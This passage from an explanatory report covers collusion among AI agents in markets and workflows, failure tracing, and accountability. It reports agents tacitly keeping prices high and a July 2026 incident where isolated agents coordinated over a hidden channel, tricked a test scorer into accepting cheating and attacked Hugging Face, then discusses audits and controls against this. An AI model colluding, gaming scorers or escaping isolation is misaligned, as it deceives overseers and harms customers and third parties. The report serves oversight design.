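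Some of that rise may reflect ordinary teamwork. In a message the researchers give as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which job it will take and suggests they avoid duplicating work. A manager would normally welcome that. The researchers did find a reliable advantage for one model, GPT-4.1 mini, after running it on 50 versions of the task. But they had picked this model because its first results were high, and they call the finding exploratory.

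The experiment gives firmer evidence about which agents to watch. When the researchers told hospital agents to pursue goals of their own, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies succeeded more reliably than groups of ordinary departments. At the furniture maker, the payment agent and the validator have similar influence.

A real incident in July 2026 came closer to explicit collusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

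Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents worked together to get a test's scorer to accept cheating. This was against the interests of OpenAI, which ran the test, and the attack harmed a third party. The incident therefore fits the definition of collusion, and it shows that a large group of agents can coordinate through a channel that nobody meant them to have. It doesn't show how often agents do this in ordinary work. It also isn't a case of workers colluding with a validator, because the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not get its cooperation.

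### How much depends on artificial settings?

Sceptics can point out that the market experiments make collusion easy. The same few sellers compete for hundreds of periods, no others enter, and every agent usually sees every price. Language models are also trained on economics textbooks and may recognise the game. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion weakens when the agents differ in patience or data, or when there are more of them. In the team experiments, researchers gave the agents a private channel and often a motive to collude.

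It is also doubtful that all of these high prices are collusion. Some economists have shown that simpler pricing programs can end up with high prices because they stop exploring too early, without any strategy of reward and punishment. Lee's results show signs of this. After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini and Claude agents lowered their own price only about one time in five, so a seller had little reason to expect permanent punishment for undercutting. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00, which was bad for customers and also earned each agent less than half of what it would have earned by competing.

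But customers pay the high price whatever the agents intended. Fish and colleagues' test with replaced plans also shows that worries about price wars have some effect on prices, even if inertia explains part of the result. Lee cites evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, although it concerns older software. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

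The evidence is fairly good that pricing agents can keep prices high without being told to, at least in small, stable markets. The evidence that agents on a team collude spontaneously is much weaker, apart from the July incident. None of these experiments tested whether a worker colludes with its validator. The furniture maker has more reason to worry that its suppliers' agents will keep timber prices high than that its own validator will conspire with the payment agent, but it can still take some inexpensive precautions.

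### Making collusion harder

Using different models for the worker and the validator may not prevent collusion. Mixing models can backfire in a market, as it did with Lee's Gemini and Claude agents, and Keppo and colleagues found that a larger and a smaller model colluded almost as well as two equal ones. A different model may still be worth using as a validator because it makes somewhat different mistakes. It might also lack a goal that the worker picked up in training, but no result here shows that it would.

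*Separate rewards* matter more when collusion comes from a shared goal. If the payment agent is instructed to pay invoices on time, the validator should be told only to give correct verdicts, with no mention of payment targets. Agents with separate interests can still collude, as the pricing agents did when they worked for different firms but kept prices high because both firms gained. The validator's goal therefore has to make refusing a wrong payment better than approving it, whatever the payment agent does.

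The case for *fewer channels* is mixed. Pricing agents can collude through their prices alone, so banning messages wouldn't stop them. Limiting the data they see may help, since in Keppo and colleagues' experiment the price increase fell from 22 to 7 per cent when one seller had less data. Inside a company, the payment agent and the validator don't need to talk privately, because the orchestrator can pass on the proposed payment in fixed fields and return the verdict. But the company also has to check that the agents are isolated, as OpenAI's agents were supposed to be. It should still keep some channels open, because Nakamura and colleagues found that agents were better at rejecting false claims when they could check them with several other agents.

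*Rotation* makes retaliation rarer. Suppose an agent meets one of four equally likely partners in each period, and only the partner it betrayed will punish it. With the profits from the timber example, the threshold for collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because the punishment falls in only one period out of four on average. The benefit disappears if the partners tell each other about betrayals. Rotation also doesn't prevent collusion between agents that share a goal, and four copies of one model with the same instructions may well share one. None of the experiments tested rotation.

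The best direct evidence is for an *outside audit*. Nakamura and colleagues told two agents to favour each other, and had a separate model read their private channel and report any private deals on the common board. Over 40 paired runs, this cut the pair's average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. The auditor ran on the same model as the agents it watched, so a validator can be useful even when it shares their model, if it is outside the arrangement. However, the researchers had shown the auditor where to look, which made its task easy.

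Forbidding collusion in the prompt does not always work. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini agents responded to an explicit instruction to avoid it. But in *Institutional AI* (2026), an experiment with firms that chose how much to produce, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did, according to Lee's summary. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that the same kind of agent could settle near competitive prices or well above them depending on how companies deployed it, and concluded that audits have to cover deployment as well as the prompt and the model.

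The furniture maker can do much of this with ordinary software. A program that neither agent can influence can compare each payment on the bank statement with its purchase order. It would find the extra €500 whether the agents had colluded or made the same mistake. To help tell which happened, someone in accounts can submit the same €4,650 payment to the validator under another agent's name, repeating the test several times because a model's verdicts vary. If the validator approves the payment as often as before, a shared mistake is more likely than collusion.

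## When a workflow fails, can the cause be found?

Suppose the furniture maker has paid the full €4,310, including the €160 for express delivery that nobody agreed to. A program that compares the bank statement with the original orders finds the difference and traces it to the payment agent, which sent the transfer. But the error occurred earlier in the workflow. The payment agent had a valid credential and the validator's approval, and it paid the total shown on the purchase order at the time.

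*AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which a team of agents had to work out how many days remained on a Spotify subscription. One diagnostic tool attributed the failure to the agent that writes the final answer, because that agent hadn't given a valid one. Another tool compared the run with a successful run of the same task and found that a different agent, which writes code, had rounded the number wrongly.

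### Working back from the bank

Someone in accounts has to trace the payment backwards to find the error. In this version of the example, the company also has a records agent that keeps purchase orders up to date.

| Point in the workflow | What the investigator finds | What the system must have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | The payment agent sent €4,310 | The tool call, its inputs, the time and the bank's reply |
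| Permission | The orchestrator issued a credential for €4,310 | Who issued it, its limits and the reason |
| Validator's verdict | Approved, because the invoice matched the order | The evidence the validator received, its model and its instructions |
| Purchase order | The records agent had raised the total by €160 | The old and new totals and the message behind the change |
| Enquiry agent's summary | "Express delivery confirmed" | The summary and the full reply it summarised |
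| Supplier's reply | "Express delivery, ordered by your workshop manager" | The question, the artifact and the task number |

The company's sent mail contains only the manager's question, "Could this come any sooner?", so the supplier's reply was wrong. The validator did its check correctly, since the invoice matched the order it received. If the orchestrator had stored only the word "approved", the investigator couldn't tell whether the validator had compared the totals. And if the database had kept only the current total of each order, the investigator couldn't trace the error any further.

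### One identifier across several programs

These records are spread across the logs of several programs, which may handle hundreds of invoices at once. Distributed tracing links the records that belong to the same job. The program that starts a job creates a random identifier and sends it with each request, and every program that handles the job writes the identifier in its log. The record of each operation also includes the operation's number and the number of the operation that called it, so software can arrange the records as a tree.

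Model Context Protocol's release candidate for the July 2026 revision documents how to do this in MCP. It places three fields from existing web standards in the `_meta` block of a request:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7a3f0c52e1d84b6f9c20a1b45de8f713-51c9e07ab2d4f386-01",
  "tracestate": "timber=a81",
  "baggage": "invoice=2093"
}
```

The long number in `traceparent` identifies the whole trace, and the shorter one after it identifies the calling operation. The final `01` means the caller may have recorded the trace. `tracestate` holds data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` holds labels that developers choose. Some MCP software already used these fields, but fixed names let tools from different makers follow a call from the application to the server and on to whatever the server calls next. The revision also deprecates MCP's own logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry,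 an open standard, for structured monitoring data.

Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. That is enough to find slow programs, but a payment workflow needs to keep every trace. Tracing can also miss the link between two jobs when they are connected only through stored data. The records agent changed the order while handling the enquiry, and the payment began later as a separate job with its own identifier. To connect the two jobs, the order has to store the identifier of the job that changed it.

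A2A has an example extension called Traceability. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026), it adds identifiers for linking records across agents but defines neither a tamper-evident log nor a way to replay what happened. Even without the extension, both companies' records include the task number.

### When the trail reaches another company

The furniture maker can send its trace identifier to the supplier, but the supplier keeps its records in its own systems. From outside, the trace ends at task-88 and its artifact. Because A2A keeps agents opaque to each other, the investigator can't see how the supplier's agent arrived at its reply.

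The identifier is still useful because it lets the supplier find the right run if the furniture maker asks. The supplier could then release the one search result behind its claim without sharing the rest of its records. The two companies' contract should cover such releases and how long each company keeps its logs, because a request after three months is useless if the supplier deletes its logs after one month. The companies should also keep confidential details out of `baggage`, which may travel to every program further down the chain.

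### Can a model find the error?

Reading traces by hand is slow. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the decisive error in each failure, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent about 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels.

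The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time. It was better at finding the exact step when it judged the log one step at a time, but was still right only 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for choosing a step at random. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy in naming the step fell to nearly zero. The methods were more useful in aggregate. In the one hand-built system, all of them identified the agent that made the most decisive errors, so a developer would know where to start even if many of the individual diagnoses were wrong.

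*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the best result on the full dataset as of October 2026. Its system identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the exact step in 52.7 per cent. The system first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and has a model judge whether a correct action at each point would have made the run succeed.

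In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12. At step 16, a second agent compared two rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, so the total at step 19 was five instead of six. The system correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

DeFA's 52.7 per cent is for Who&When, where about two-thirds of the logs have at most ten steps. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison on the 58 longer logs from the hand-built system. The best step accuracy was 29.3 per cent, though DeFA wasn't included. *BLADE* (2026) reports a higher average step accuracy than DeFA, 57.6 per cent across five sets of logs. But simply showing a model the whole log achieved 52 per cent on those sets. The same method found the exact step less than 18 per cent of the time in Deng and colleagues' tests on Who&When, so the five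 sets were probably much easier.

An investigator may not need the exact step, since knowing it to within three steps would save most of the reading. With one of the three models that Deng and colleagues tried, the simple method came that close to the error 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 69.0 per cent for DeFA.

### Failures without a single cause

A score can also reflect where errors tend to occur in a log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested rules that ignore the log's contents. On the hand-built system in Who&When, always naming the last step is right 12 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues' three basic methods reached at most 8.8 per cent on the same system with GPT-4o, and one reached 13.8 per cent with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. DeFA's accuracy is well above that of any rule that ignores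 the log's contents on this dataset.

The researchers also replayed 596 failed runs by customer-service agents. They could find a step after which success was no longer possible in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the job. People who label such runs have to pick a step, and by convention they pick the one where the agent stopped.

The €160 payment has the opposite problem, because several corrections would have prevented it. The supplier's agent could have read the manager's message correctly, the enquiry agent could have reported that the claim was unconfirmed, or the records agent could have refused to change an order based only on a supplier's claim. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the supplier's error is the decisive one because it came first. But the furniture maker can't repair the supplier's agent, and another supplier may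 make a similar claim, so the furniture maker should fix the records agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a set of expert-labelled failures that allows for more than one view of the cause, which is closer to what an investigator faces.

### From diagnosis to repair

Mulian and colleagues, at IBM, tried to turn diagnoses into repairs. *AgentFixer* has fifteen tools that detect faults in prompts, inputs and outputs, and two that look for root causes. Some of the fifteen detectors are simple programs, such as a check for broken Python code, but most use a model as a judge. One root-cause tool reads the agents' raw output, and the other looks for patterns in what the detectors report.

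The researchers applied the tools to CUGA, IBM's own multi-agent system, on 24 tasks. Detection rates ranged from 64 to 88 per cent, but many of the problems were minor and caused no failure, so a long list of faults doesn't by itself identify the cause. Comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task explained the failure better than examining the failed run alone in 12 of 26 pairs, and equally well in the other 14. The researchers judged the explanations themselves. The method also needs a successful run, which a company may not have for an unusual invoice.

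They then revised CUGA's prompts by hand, for instance by correcting examples that contradicted the instructions. On 204 web tasks, the share that GPT-4o solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 47 to 52 per cent. Llama 4's share rose from 38 to 46 per cent and Mistral Medium's from 35 to 42. The average success rate per attempt rose by only 3 or 4 percentage points, and a few tasks that had worked before now failed. They did not compare these results with those of engineers who revised the prompts without the tools.

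Deng and colleagues provide better evidence that diagnosis helps. They gave DeFA's findings to an existing method that rewrites an agent's instructions after failures. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than when the method used its own analysis.

### When every output looks valid

Some failures leave no faulty message to find. Khan calls one of them stale generation, in which an agent acts on outdated data, as in the earlier flight-booking example. If agent *i* reads a value at time *r*ᵢ and acts on it at *w*ᵢ, and agent *j* writes a different value at *w*ⱼ, the failure occurs when

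*r*ᵢ < *w*ⱼ < *w*ᵢ.

Suppose a payment agent reads an order total of €4,310 at 10:00:00, and the validator reads the same figure at 10:00:03. At 10:00:05, someone in accounts notices that the total is €160 too high and restores it to €4,150. At 10:00:12, the validator approves the payment, still €4,310, and the bank receives it. All three did the right thing with the information they had. A model that reads the messages one by one will find nothing wrong, so the investigator needs the times and the version of the order that each agent read.

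In Khan's tests with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1, 35 and 100 per cent of sessions, depending on the type of work. Khan designed the work at both extremes to produce those results, so they don't show how common the problem is. In follow-up tests, how often an outdated value changed an agent's decision depended on the agent's role, from never for an agent that worked independently to always for one that assessed other work. Validators may therefore be especially vulnerable to outdated values.

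In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, Khan reproduced a related fault in which one update silently overwrote another. Khan argues that failure taxonomies largely omit such faults because agents rarely compete for the same data in current benchmarks.

The remedy, well known from databases, is for a program to check just before the transfer whether the order has changed since the agents read it, and to start again if it has. In Khan's tests, a check of this kind added about 8 per cent to token use on one type of work. Locking the data while an agent works raised token use to as much as 1.6 times the original with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude.

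### What the protocols can't express

Even a complete set of records may not show how a group of agents reached a decision. Kang and Diponegoro checked the specifications of five protocols for six features: rules for membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a person, and an audit log that reveals tampering and allows a replay. Of the 30 combinations of protocol and feature, they rated none as fully supported, 6 as partial and 24 as absent. No protocol had voting, a record of dissent or escalation to a person. If two of the furniture maker's validators disagree, an A2A message can carry the minority view as text, but the standard has no field for requiring other software to preserve it.

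Extensions to A2A could in principle supply all six features, because they can add new data, requests and task states. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had written such an extension by June 2026. They consider MCP a poor fit because each agent would have to be both a client and a server. They conclude that governance is a missing layer above the protocols rather than a missing feature, but their own assessment of A2A suggests an extension might be enough. Some of the features matter more than others. A company that pays invoices needs escalation and an audit log, but it can do without votes among agents.

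Some of their protocol descriptions are wrong or out of date. They date A2A's move to the Linux Foundation to 2026, but it happened in June 2025, and they treat IBM's ACP as a separate protocol although it had merged into A2A. They rate MCP's audit support as partial, in part because of its sessions, which the July revision removed. The revision's trace fields make records easier to connect but don't reveal tampering. They also find no escalation in A2A, although a task can pause for authorisation and the specification's examples include approval by a person. A2A probably deserves "partial" under their criteria, since it doesn't specify when an agent must ask.

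### Cause and responsibility

Finding the step that caused a loss doesn't settle who has to pay for it. The supplier's agent made the first mistake over the €160, but the furniture maker chose to let an agent change orders without approval. Whether the supplier must return the money depends on the contract and on what the two companies agreed. The manager's original message therefore matters more than either agent's account of it.

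A company can't easily escape responsibility by blaming its agent. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer because the chatbot on its website had given them wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision came from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts, but a company would be unwise to rely on the same argument.

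Singapore published a voluntary framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026. Under it, organisations that deploy agents should limit in advance what the agents can do, decide which actions need a person's approval, and test and monitor the agents. They should also give users the information and training to use agents responsibly. People remain accountable throughout, so to follow the framework, the furniture maker would have to name someone who answers for changes to its orders.

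The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect by October 2026. Those duties require developers to build systems that log events automatically. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Paying a timber invoice probably doesn't count as high-risk, so the furniture maker would have to decide for itself how long to keep its logs. Six months may be too short if a dispute over an invoice could reach court years later.
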